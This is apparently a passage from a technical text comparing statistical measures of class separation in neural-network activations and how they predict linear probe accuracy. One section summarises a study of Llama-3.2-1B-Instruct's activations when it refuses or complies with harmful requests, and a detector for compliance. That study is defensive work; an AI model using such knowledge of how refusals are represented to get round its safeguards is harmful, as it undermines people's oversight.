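Randomly assigned labels give 2nm/(n + m) such connections on average, so the average H is 0. With 10 points in each class, that average is 10 connections, and H is 0.6 if there are only 4 and 0.9 if there is only 1. With more points, H gets closer to 1 for well-separated classes.

All these measures take more computation than the trace SNR because they use the distance between every pair of points. For 600 activations of 4,096 numbers each, that is 179,700 distances and about 740 million multiplications per layer. A modern computer can do this quickly, but ten times as many activations take about a hundred times as much computation.

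### Measures of the whole distribution

Other measures compare the full distributions of the two classes. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic does so along one line. For every threshold t, it takes the share of each class at or below t, and it reports the largest difference between the two shares:

KS = max over t of |F_A(t) − F_B(t)|

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic ranges from 0 to 1, and computing it requires little more than sorting the projected activations. For two normal distributions with the same variance and a d' of 2, it is 0.68. It also resists outliers. Suppose each class has 100 points and one point moves 100 standard deviations away. KS changes by at most 0.01, but the variance of that class rises from 1 to about 100, and d' falls from 2 to less than 0.5.

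The overlap coefficient is the area that the two probability densities have in common:

overlap = ∫ min(f_A(x), f_B(x)) dx

This measure of overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. Computing it requires estimating the densities first, with a histogram or a smoothing method, so the result depends on the bin width or the amount of smoothing. The estimation is practical in one dimension but not in thousands.

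The earlier example of two normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 3 shows how KS and the overlap differ. D-prime is 0, KS is 0.24 and the overlap is 0.52. The KS value implies that the best single threshold classifies 62 per cent of points correctly, while the overlap implies that the best possible rule classifies 74 per cent correctly. That rule needs two thresholds because it assigns the middle of the line to the narrow class and both ends to the wide one.

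Both measures still depend on which line the points are projected onto. Along the horizontal axis of the exclusive-or pattern, both classes have half their points at 1 and half at −1, so KS is 0 and the overlap is 1. Along the diagonal through (1, 1), class A lies at ±1.41 and class B at 0, so KS is 0.5 and the overlap is 0. The difference of means is zero, so it can't be used to choose the line.

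Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids choosing a line. It uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two points are:

MMD² = average k within A + average k within B − 2 × average k between A and B

A common kernel is exp(−distance²/(2h²)), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With this kernel, MMD² ranges from 0 to 2, and with unlimited data it is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. The bandwidth h sets how quickly the kernel falls with distance. In the exclusive-or pattern, MMD² is 0.75 with a bandwidth of 1 but only 0.0004 with a bandwidth of 10. If activations grow from layer to layer, a fixed bandwidth may suit one layer and not another, so changes in MMD² across layers can partly reflect the scale of the activations.

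The other scores are closely related to MMD. If the kernel is the dot product, MMD² becomes ‖Δ‖², the numerator of the trace SNR, and again cannot detect differences between classes whose means are equal. If the kernel is the negative of the distance, MMD² equals the two-class GDV up to a constant factor and sign.

### Measures of linear separation and of pairing

Some alternatives still have the blind spot. In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) subtract every point in one class from every point in the other, then look for the direction along which the largest share of these differences is positive. This share is the AUROC along that direction, so the score is the highest AUROC that any linear direction can achieve on the data.

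Finding this direction exactly is too slow for large datasets, so Zhang and colleagues replace the share with a ratio that has a closed-form solution: the squared sum of the projected differences, divided by the sum of their squares. With averages in place of sums, this ratio equals

M² / (M² + 2)

where M is the Mahalanobis distance. For M = 2 it is 0.67. The sums multiply this value by the number of pairs, which is 90,000 for 300 points per class, so sample sizes must match before values are comparable. Zhang and colleagues wanted a measure less sensitive to outliers than Fisher's method. But since this ratio depends only on M, it has the same sensitivity and the same blind spot.

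They also state a theorem that the best linear accuracy is never lower than the best share of positive differences. This isn't true in general. If six points lie on a line in the order B, B, A, B, A, A, then 8 of the 9 pairs are in the right order, but the best threshold classifies only 5 of the 6 points correctly.

Manifold capacity measures how many dimensions the classes need to stay separable. As Bhattarai and Alhanai define it,

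capacity = 2 / N_crit

where N_crit is the smallest number of dimensions in which a random projection of the two classes is linearly separable with high probability. If 40 dimensions are enough, the capacity is 0.05; if 10 are enough, it is 0.2. The maximum is 2, when a single random line separates the classes. The direct way to compute it is expensive, since it tests many random projections at each candidate number of dimensions.

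Capacity depends on the edges of the clouds, whereas the trace SNR depends on their averages. Suppose two clouds of 300 points are far apart, but one mislabelled point lies in the middle of the wrong cloud. The trace SNR barely changes, but the capacity falls to zero because no flat boundary can separate the classes in any projection. Capacity also misses the ring and the exclusive-or pattern, because no flat boundary separates those classes either. When the labels are random, capacity depends on the number of points, which typically become separable once there are about half as many dimensions as points. 600 randomly labelled points therefore give a capacity of about 2/300, or 0.007.

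Mean alignment uses the pairing of inputs, which signal-to-noise ignores. Bhattarai and Alhanai subtract the negative activation from the positive one in each matched pair, then average the cosine similarity between these differences and their overall mean. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Suppose both clouds have a vertical variance of 100, as at layer A, but every pair differs by exactly (2, 0). The alignment is 1, its maximum, while the trace SNR is 0.02. Computing mean alignment takes only one pass through the pairs.

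| Measure | Range | Value if the classes do not differ | Main cost | Value for the exclusive-or pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace SNR | 0 upwards | 0 | One pass through the data | 0 |
| Silhouette score | −1 to 1 | About 0 | All pairwise distances | 0.29 |
| Share of same-label neighbours | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | All pairwise distances | 1 |
| GDV (lower is better) | −1 to about 0 | 0 | All pairwise distances | −0.21 |
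| Henze-Penrose | About 0 to 1 | 0 | Pairwise distances and a tree | Close to 1 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0 to 1 | 0 | Sorting along one line | 0 or 0.5, depending on the line |
| Overlap (lower is better) | 0 to 1 | 1 | Estimating two densities | 1 or 0, depending on the line |
| MMD² | 0 to 2 | 0 | All pairwise similarities | 0.75 with bandwidth 1 |
| Manifold capacity | 0 to 2 | Depends on sample size | Many separability tests | 0 |

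The values for classes that do not differ assume large samples, except for capacity.

### What these measures showed about depth

Researchers first used several of these measures on image classifiers, to track how separation changes from input to output. Schilling and colleagues trained networks with 15 hidden layers on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, then computed the GDV on test images. Separation began to improve at the first layer for digits, after the second for clothing and after the fifth for photographs. In all three cases it improved rapidly for five layers, then more slowly or not at all. At the end of the rapid phase, the GDV was about −0.4 for digits, −0.3 for clothing and −0.1 for photographs.

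Networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers all followed the same curve on the photographs, with the shallower ones stopping earlier along it. Schilling and colleagues also trained a network on digits without labels, and its GDV for the digit classes still improved for about 30 layers before getting worse. Separability that improves with depth therefore doesn't show that training targeted the labelled concept.

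Zarka and colleagues measured a ratio that extends the squared Mahalanobis distance to several classes. In their eight-layer network for CIFAR-10, it was 1.8 at the input and 11, 13, 11, 15, 15, 22, 25 and 40 after successive layers. The growth was uneven because the layers alternate between two operations. The even-numbered layers shrink the scatter within classes, and the ratio rose at every one of them. The odd-numbered layers move the class means apart but also reduce the number of dimensions, which can discard some of the separation, as happened at layer 3.

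He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, reported a much more regular pattern. Their measure, D, is Papyan's measure of neural collapse without the division by the number of classes, so for two equal classes it is 4/d'². They found that each layer multiplies D by roughly the same factor ρ:

D after layer l ≈ ρˡ × D at the input

In a 20-layer network trained on the clothing pictures, ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every 3.5 layers. For two classes, d' would therefore grow by about 11 per cent per layer. Across networks of 4, 8 and 20 layers and three training methods, the correlation between layer number and the logarithm of D was between −0.997 and −1.000.

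The pattern does not always hold. He and Su measured it on the training data, late in training, when the network fits those data. In the 20-layer network, it began to appear only after about 100 passes through the data. It did not appear without batch normalization, a step that rescales a layer's outputs to a common mean and variance. In residual networks, where inputs can skip over groups of layers, it held from one group to the next but not from layer to layer. In a March 2023 draft, He and Su added that it did not seem to hold for language models such as BERT. They suggested that this may be because these models learn features of tokens rather than of whole sentences.

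*Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (Shi, Pan and Dokmanić, 2025) explains when a network's layers contribute equally to separating the classes. It measures separation by the logarithm of total within-class variance over total between-class variance, which for two equal classes is log(2/trace SNR). The main experiments used networks with seven hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits. They varied how nonlinear the layers were, from purely linear to a full ReLU, and how much randomness there was in training, using noisy data, the learning rate, the batch size and dropout (randomly setting some activations to zero).

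With strong nonlinearity and little randomness, the later layers produced most of the separation. More randomness evened out the layers' contributions, and still more shifted most of the separation to the early layers. The way a network is trained can therefore change how much each layer contributes, even when the architecture stays the same.

Their model for this is a row of blocks joined by springs, fixed at one end and pulled at the other. The stretch of each spring stands for the separation added by one layer. Friction stands for nonlinearity, and random jolts stand for noise in training. Without friction or jolts, all the springs stretch equally, as in He and Su's law. With friction μ→ against movement towards the pull and spring stiffness k, each spring stretches more than the one before it by

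μ→ / k

Friction absorbs some of the pull at every block, so the springs furthest from the pull stretch least. Strong jolts also move blocks backwards, against a friction μ←, and the difference becomes

(μ→ − μ←) / (2k)

Suppose k = 1, μ→ = 0.1 and μ← = 0.2. Without jolts, each spring stretches 0.1 more than the previous one, and with strong jolts, it stretches 0.05 less. At some intermediate jolt strength, the stretches are equal. The model reproduces the shapes of the curves, but it is an analogy, not a derivation from how networks compute.

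Shi and colleagues also found that networks whose layers contributed evenly to separation usually had the highest test accuracy, although the differences were often small. In one comparison, with a single run per setting, learning rates of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 gave accuracies of 91.9, 92.5 and 90.0 per cent, and the rate of 0.001 gave the straightest separation curve. On CIFAR-10 with varying learning rates, the best networks had slightly uneven curves, with later layers contributing more.

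He and Su's measure and the ratio of total variances gave similar curves for ReLU networks, but for purely linear networks, He and Su's measure missed differences between layers that the ratio showed.

### Separation of random labels

To test what happens when there are no real classes to separate, Waagen and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, so that each of the ten "classes" was a mixture of all the real categories. They trained five small networks on these labels for 200 passes through the data. Each network had four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, followed by two dense layers, which combine all their inputs. They then computed the Henze-Penrose statistic for all 45 pairs of classes at every layer.

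On the training images, the average stayed close to 0 from the input through the convolutional layers. The first dense layer and its ReLU together raised it by about 0.25, and the second dense layer raised it by another 0.75, to almost exactly 1. On validation images, which also had random labels, it did not rise consistently at any layer. The last two layers had memorised the training labels, and the profile on the training images looked like that of an excellent classifier.

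The Henze-Penrose statistic does not fit a direction or boundary, and its average for random labels is normally 0. It still reached 1 because the network had been fitted to those labels. The same could happen to the trace SNR, d' or any other score computed on those activations. Cross-validating a probe would not help, because the final layer gives a memorised label for every training image, so a probe fitted to half of them would also classify the other half correctly. Detecting the problem requires images that the network was not trained on.

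Scores measured on training data can also exaggerate real separation. With the true CIFAR-10 labels, the last dense layer raised the average statistic by 0.15 to 0.29 on training images but by only 0.06 to 0.12 on validation images. Schilling and colleagues likewise found better GDVs on training data than on test data at every layer.

A language model can't have memorised labels it has never seen, so a score on newly written statements avoids this problem. If the model was fine-tuned on the same labelled examples, it could have memorised their labels, so the researcher needs to compute the profile on examples held out from both the fine-tuning and the fitting of the probe.

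## How well do the scores predict probe accuracy?

If both classes follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with the same covariance, and each input is equally likely to come from either class, the classes' means and variances determine a probe's accuracy exactly. Real activations meet these conditions only approximately, but the formulas for this idealised case show which scores should track accuracy and how far the others can deviate from it.

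### The exact case

A linear probe projects each activation onto a direction and compares the result with a threshold. When the projected classes have equal variance, the best threshold is halfway between their means, d'/2 standard deviations from each. The probe therefore misclassifies a point only if noise pushes it more than d'/2 standard deviations towards the other class. If Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean, then

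accuracy = Φ(d'/2)

AUROC compares a random member of one class with a random member of the other. The difference between their projections is, on average, the gap between the means. Its variance is the sum of the two classes' variances, so its standard deviation is √2 times that of a single class. The chance that the difference has the right sign is

AUROC = Φ(d'/√2)

The best linear probe uses the direction with the largest d', so its accuracy is Φ(M/2) and its AUROC is Φ(M/√2), where M is the Mahalanobis distance. In this idealised case, no nonlinear rule can do better.

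If the clouds at the three imaginary layers are normal, the formulas give these values:

| | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace SNR | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy along the difference of means | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Best linear accuracy | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Best linear AUROC | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The trace SNR at layer A is about a thirteenth of its value at layer B, yet a probe makes about half as many errors at A (16 per cent against 31). The trace SNR is also the same at B and C, although the best probe at C makes fewer than half as many errors as the best probe at B. D-prime along the difference of means correctly ranks A above B but does not reflect the advantage of C. Only the Mahalanobis distance ranks all three layers correctly.

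Since d'² is at least twice the trace SNR, the AUROC along the difference of means is at least Φ(√trace SNR). This lower limit is 0.69 for layer B, where the actual AUROC is 0.76, and 0.56 for layer A, where the actual AUROC is 0.92. The limit is therefore of little use when most of the noise lies in directions other than the difference of means.

The AUROC formula requires fewer assumptions than the accuracy formula. It holds for any ratio of class sizes, and it still holds if the classes have different variances along the line, because it uses only the sum of the variances. The accuracy formula requires equal variances and equal class sizes. If 90 per cent of inputs are in one class, for example, a probe can score 0.90 without using the activations.

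Both formulas need normality. Cantelli's inequality, which applies to any distribution, guarantees less. It implies that a threshold halfway between the means has an accuracy of at least

d'² / (d'² + 4)

This worst-case accuracy equals the between/total ratio that LayerNavigator uses to rank layers. For a d' of 4, the guaranteed accuracy is 0.80, while normally distributed classes would give 0.98. Accuracy can also be much higher than d' suggests. Suppose the projection of class A is 0.01 for 99 per cent of inputs and 100 for the rest, and class B has the same values with negative signs. A threshold at 0 makes no errors, but the outliers inflate the variance so much that d' is only 0.2. Projections usually add up many coordinates, which tends to make them roughly normal, unless a few coordinates dominate or the classes split into separate clusters.

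### Equal ratios, different accuracy

The trace SNR fails at layer A because it ignores the direction of the mean difference. The principal axes of a covariance are perpendicular directions along which the data's components are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalues are the variances along those axes. The eigenvalues are 1 and 100 at layer A, 4 and 4 at layer B, and 0.4 and 7.6 at layer C. The condition number, which is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, is 100 for A, 1 for B and 19 for C.

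The squared Mahalanobis distance is smallest when the mean difference lies along the widest axis of the clouds and largest when it lies along the narrowest:

‖Δ‖² / largest eigenvalue ≤ M² ≤ ‖Δ‖² / smallest eigenvalue

The upper limit is the lower limit multiplied by the condition number. Rotating Δ from the narrow axis to the wide one changes neither its length nor the total variance, so the trace SNR stays the same. At layer A, this rotation reduces the best accuracy from 0.84 to 0.54. At layer C, the best accuracy can range from 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the direction of Δ. At layer B, rotating Δ can't change the best accuracy.

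*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) proves a version of this result for any number of classes. With T classes, separability along the best direction can differ by a factor of up to (T − 1) times the condition number, even when the between-class and within-class totals are the same.

Fu and colleagues needed the result to explain a puzzle about how language models represent numbers. They trained several models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same text, then examined the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, which are the vectors these tokens start with before the first layer. In every model, the embeddings had a pattern that repeats every ten numbers and appears as a spike in their frequency spectrum. Fu and colleagues prove that the power at period 10 and its harmonics determines the total between-class variance of the ten last digits, and that the remaining power determines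 the total within-class variance. The spectrum therefore determines the trace Fisher ratio but not the condition number.

A linear probe could read the last digit from the transformer's embeddings with about 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On the embeddings of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time, the probe did no better than guessing, although the LSTM had more power at period 10. The LSTM's separability along the best direction was about a hundredth of the transformer's, and the condition number of its within-class covariance was 8,569. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer, the condition number fell to 1,048 and the probe's accuracy rose to about 45 per cent. These results compare networks, but the same algebra applies to comparing layers.

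They also show that the distance between class means is, by itself, a poor predictor of probe accuracy. In a simple case of their construction, each number from 0 to 999 is placed at its own value on a line. The means of the even and odd numbers are 1 apart, and stretching the line a thousandfold moves them 1,000 apart. But even and odd numbers alternate, so at either scale no threshold classifies more than 50.1 per cent of the numbers correctly.

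The claim in their theorem that no linear probe can beat chance when the class means are equal is too strong. It is true of normal classes with the same covariance, but not of the earlier example, in which two classes share a mean and have standard deviations of 1 and 3.

### The isotropic assumption

The condition number matters unless it is 1, which means that the noise is isotropic. *Emotion2Skill* assumes isotropic noise and reports that, at layer 24 of the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B, the within-class covariance differs from an isotropic one by less than 12 per cent in Frobenius norm.

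The effective dimension gives a sense of how even that is. It counts the directions over which the variance is spread:

effective dimension = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues)

Layer B has an effective dimension of 2, because its two directions have equal variance. The effective dimension is 1.02 for layer A and 1.1 for layer C. A covariance within 12 per cent of isotropic must have an effective dimension of at least 98.6 per cent (1 − 0.12²) of the number of coordinates.

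The figure in *Emotion2Skill* would be very unusual for a full activation. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found that very few principal axes accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. The *Emotion2Skill* figure may describe only the small space of 27 emotion directions onto which the paper projects the activations.

The layer comparison in *Emotion2Skill* shows that the ratio is an imperfect guide to accuracy. The paper classified text by the emotion direction that each activation most resembled, and counted an answer as correct if it matched any of the text's labels.

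| Layer of Qwen3-8B | Trace Fisher ratio | Accuracy (guessing gives 8.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.52 | 21.7% |
| 22 | 1.21 | 30.5% |
| 24 | 2.08 | 37.2% |

Both measures peak at layer 24, but they differ on layers 20 and 22. Unequal noise is one possible reason. Another is that 27 emotions form 351 pairs, and a few widely separated pairs can raise the average without helping the classifier tell similar emotions apart. That would happen even if the noise were isotropic. *Emotion2Skill* sensibly chose its layer by validation accuracy and used the ratio only as a diagnostic.

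### A low score with a good detector

The effective dimension also helps to show how good a classifier can be when the trace SNR is low. Rearranged, the earlier conversion between trace SNR and d' is

d'² = 2 × trace SNR × (total variance / variance along the line)

Suppose the mean difference lies along a direction of average variance, where the average gives each principal axis a weight in proportion to its variance. The fraction in brackets then equals the effective dimension exactly, so

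d'² = 2 × trace SNR × effective dimension

At layer B this gives 2 × 0.25 × 2 = 1, as it should.

In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Xu recorded Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's activations while it responded to harmful requests, averaged them over the first eight tokens of each response, and compared refusals with compliant responses. The trace SNR peaked at only 0.275, at layer 9. If all the noise lay along the line between the two groups' means, the AUROC at that layer would be 0.70.

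Xu then built a detector at layer 9. It scores a response by its average distance to the five nearest refusals in the training data minus its average distance to the five nearest compliant responses. Its AUROC on held-out responses was 0.960, which corresponds to a d' of 2.48 by the Gaussian formula. A trace SNR of 0.275 would give that d' if the effective dimension were about 11. That dimension is modest for activations with 2,048 coordinates, so the SNR and the AUROC don't conflict.

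The figure of 11 is only a rough reconciliation, because the detector isn't a linear probe and can use differences that the means don't show. The refusals formed a tight cluster, with held-out refusals at an average distance of 1.33 from their nearest training refusals. The compliant responses were scattered, about as far from other compliant responses (2.98) as from refusals (2.91). The detector may therefore succeed partly by recognising when a response lies outside the refusal cluster, as with the ring around a central cluster.

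The test set contained only 14 compliant responses, so each one accounts for 7 per cent of the AUROC. An AUROC of 0.92 would imply an effective dimension of about 7, and 0.99 would imply about 20. The trace SNR is uncertain too, because Xu computed it from only 33 compliant training responses, and small samples inflate this score.

The same detector does much worse on other measures. Its accuracy was 0.883, but 226 of the 240 test responses were refusals, so labelling every response a refusal would have scored 0.942. The accuracy and the reported F1 score of 0.481, which combines misses and false alarms, imply that the detector caught 13 of the 14 compliant responses but also flagged 27 refusals, so 27 of its 40 alarms were false. When one class is rare, a detector can have a high AUROC and a high d' even if most of its alarms are false.

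### Accuracy with few training examples

The Gaussian formulas describe a probe that knows the true class means. In practice it has to estimate them from examples, and the resulting errors depend on the geometry of the classes. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, worked out this dependence for the simplest probe. It averages m training examples of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the nearer average. Its accuracy on inputs from class a is Φ(SNRₐ), where the main terms are

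SNRₐ = ½ × (signal + bias/m) / √(1/(m × dimension) + overlap_b/m + overlapₐ)

Each term has a simple geometric meaning.

- Signal is the squared distance between the class means, divided by the total variance of class a. If both classes have the same total variance, it is twice the trace SNR.
- Bias is the total variance of class b divided by that of class a, minus 1. It is negative when class a is the more scattered class.
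- Dimension is the effective dimension of class a.
- Overlap is the signal multiplied by the variance that a class has along the line between the means, as a fraction of class a's total variance. The formula uses one overlap for each class.

Bias arises because the average of a few scattered points usually lies far from the true mean. New inputs from the more scattered class therefore lie too far from their own class's average, and the probe assigns too many of them to the other class. If class a has twice the variance of class b, the bias is −0.5. With a signal of 0.2 and five examples per class, this bias lowers the numerator of the formula from 0.2 to 0.1. Sorscher and colleagues note that a large negative bias can push accuracy on the scattered class below chance. The same effect explains why some networks mistook coatis (relatives of the raccoon) for numbats (small marsupials) much more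 often than the reverse.

Having many dimensions helps because two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The error in an estimated mean is then almost perpendicular to the noise in a new input, so the two rarely combine to cause a mistake. With few dimensions, the error and the noise often point in similar directions.

The overlap of class a is the only noise term that isn't divided by m, so with unlimited examples the formula reduces to ½ × signal / √overlapₐ. This is d'/2 with class a's own standard deviation, so the exact Gaussian result is a special case of the formula. More examples can't remove the error from this overlap for a probe that uses only the means, but a linear probe that also uses the covariance can avoid much of it. At layer C, for example, using the covariance raises the accuracy from 0.69 to 0.87.

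The full theory also includes a term for how far the two classes vary in the same directions. If they share a covariance, that term is as large as the dimension term, so leaving it out would make the probe look too accurate. Including it gives the following accuracies for two classes with a trace SNR of 0.1 and noise spread equally over all the effective dimensions:

| Effective dimension | Five examples per class | Unlimited examples |
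|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The trace SNR is the same in all four cells.

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on ResNet-50 and found that the errors predicted from the geometry closely matched the probe's errors. The network had been trained on 1,000 image categories, and they used the simple probe to distinguish pairs of categories drawn from 1,000 new ones. Its average accuracy was 98.6 per cent with five training images per category and 92.0 per cent with one. More elaborate rules did no better with so few examples. On raw pixels or an untrained network, accuracy was roughly 50 to 65 per cent.

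*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, a review by Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), points out that few-shot accuracy rises as the classes spread over more dimensions, while manifold capacity falls. A layer that is good for learning a new concept from five examples may therefore have a low capacity.

### What changes from layer to layer

The same improvement in accuracy can come from a larger distance between class means or from a higher effective dimension. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025) used the theory to find out which of the two changes in brains and in networks. They used scans of eight people viewing thousands of photographs, along with a model trained to predict the scans, and measured image classifiers such as AlexNet and ResNet-50.

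Across visual cortex, the SNR was most strongly related to the signal, which is the distance between class means. Regions with a larger signal tended to have a higher SNR (a correlation of 0.48), and regions with a higher dimension tended to have a slightly lower one (−0.25). In the first half of the networks' layers, the signal was essentially unrelated to the SNR (0.08), and dimension was positively related to it (0.40). The last layers switched to the brain's pattern, with rising signal and falling dimension.

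Trace-SNR profiles can be seriously misleading about probe accuracy. The signal fell steadily from the pixels through the first 50 per cent of AlexNet's layers and the first 70 per cent of ResNet-50's, while the SNR that predicts accuracy rose almost continuously. For equally scattered classes, the signal is twice the trace SNR, so the trace SNR would have fallen over those layers too.

St-Yves and colleagues also found that signal and dimension moved in opposite directions across brain regions and network layers, with a correlation of −0.86. The trade-off also appeared in untrained networks, so it may be a general property of such high-dimensional clouds. When trace SNR changes between two layers, dimension therefore often changes in the opposite direction, which can cancel some or all of the effect on accuracy. These results concern images, and the balance could differ in language models.

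The number of training examples can also change which layer is best. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2026) derives a related formula for a probe that learns many tasks from the same activations. In this formula, the error due to dimension shrinks to zero as training examples accumulate, but noise along the directions that encode the task causes error that remains however many examples are added.

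When two layers have the same trace SNR, the better one for a probe can depend on the number of labelled examples. Suppose both layers have a trace SNR of 0.1, and in each layer the two classes share a covariance. The first layer has an effective dimension of 100, with 5 per cent of the variance along the line between the class means. The second has an effective dimension of 20, with 1 per cent of the variance along that line. With five examples per class, the simple probe has an accuracy of 0.79 at the first layer and 0.75 at the second. With unlimited examples, the accuracies are 0.84 and 0.99. The first layer is therefore the better choice for a researcher with ten labelled inputs, and the second is better for one with thousands.

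### Scores that rise after accuracy has stopped

Accuracy can't exceed 1, but the signal-to-noise scores have no upper limit. The Gaussian formula shows how quickly accuracy becomes uninformative:

| Mahalanobis distance | Best accuracy | Expected errors in 200 test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 62 |
| 2 | 0.841 | 32 |
| 4 | 0.977 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 0.9987 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.99997 | 0.006 |

Raising d' from 1 to 2 prevents an average of 30 errors in a test of 200 inputs, but raising it from 6 to 8 prevents only 0.3, although the squared distance grows from 36 to 64. In about three of four such tests, the probe would make no errors at either of the larger distances. AUROC levels off even sooner and is already 0.998 at a distance of 4. Accuracy and AUROC can therefore be flat across layers while d' is still climbing. The scores are still consistent with each other, and d' can distinguish layers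 that have the same measured accuracy.

Layers with similar probe accuracy may still have very different activations. Li and Subramani trained probes to recognise a word's inflection, such as whether a noun is plural or a verb is in the past tense. In English, the accuracy of linear probes stayed between about 0.9 and 1.0 at every depth, even though the geometry of the activations changed sharply with depth in some of the models. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, single coordinates reached values of about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

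High scores also need care, because they depend on parts of the distribution that a small test set barely samples. Suppose two normal classes are 8 standard deviations apart, but 1 per cent of the labels in each class are wrong. The wrong labels reduce d' to about 6.1, for which the Gaussian formula predicts an accuracy of 0.999. The measured accuracy can't exceed 0.99, because the probe's predictions will differ from every wrong label. When scores are this high, a difference in d' between two layers may be due to a few unusual inputs.

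### Memorisation and control tasks

So far we have judged the scores by the probe's accuracy, but a probe can be accurate for reasons unrelated to the concept. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies this problem in part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as a noun, verb or one of 43 other types. Most common words nearly always have the same tag each time they appear, so a probe can score well by identifying the word and assigning its usual tag, even if the layer contains no grammatical information.

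They address this with a control task, which gives each distinct word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, in both training and test sentences. The tags don't depend on grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 on random ones. The difference, its selectivity, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, so its selectivity was only 4.5. This second probe was slightly more accurate on real tags, but it could have learned almost everything by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most common way to restrain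 such probes, didn't reliably help.

Selectivity also changed the ranking of layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer scores 0.6 points higher on accuracy, but the second scores 5.4 points higher on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps the probe with both tasks. So a small lead in accuracy is weak evidence that a layer represents a concept better.

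A control task has to assign its random labels to something that recurs in the test data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes control tasks only as assigning random labels to inputs. If every input gets its own random label, no probe can beat chance on held-out inputs, so selectivity is accuracy minus a constant. For statements about cities, a researcher could instead give each city one random label and use it for every statement that mentions that city.

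*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a chain of written reasoning into another run will recover the correct answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control gives every position a fixed random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the advantage of early positions but removes any other link between activations and labels. The real probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model, so they must detect something besides position.

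*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language because they give each word a fixed random tag, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. The best strategy for the control is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This small gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. Selectivity can mislead because accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as on the probe, which can look up a random tag only if the activations identify the word.

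This matters most when the concept is close to word identity. Li and Subramani also trained probes to recover a word's base form, such as "walk" from "walked". Accuracy in the early layers was 0.8 to 1.0, but selectivity was close to zero at every depth. They conclude that the accuracy mostly reflects surface correlations. However, any layer that identifies words clearly will make both the real task and the control easy, so low selectivity doesn't show that the layer lacks information about base forms. For inflection, where many words share a label, selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6.

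*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that memorises a separate tag for every word takes many bits to describe or to train, so it scores poorly even if it is accurate. The paper tests this on the same data as Hewitt and Liang, using a probe they had found to have low selectivity, and reports that the new measure doesn't require the careful tuning that accuracy does.

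Closed-form scores have no weights to train, but they can pick up word identity too. Suppose a dataset has 50 statements about each of 20 cities, and the activations cluster so tightly by city that nearly all the variance is between cities. If ten cities chosen at random get one label and the other ten get the opposite label, the two class means will differ by chance, and the trace SNR will average about 0.11. Adding more statements about the same cities won't lower that average. A researcher can compute this control value at every layer and compare it with the score for the real labels.

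## How does the number of examples change the scores?

Two samples from the same distribution almost never have exactly the same mean. In the example of the randomly labelled cities, chance differences between two groups of ten produced an average trace SNR of 0.11. The null value of a score is its expected value when the two classes do not differ. For the trace SNR, d' and the Mahalanobis distance, the null value is above zero and depends on the number of examples.

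### Why chance differences don't cancel

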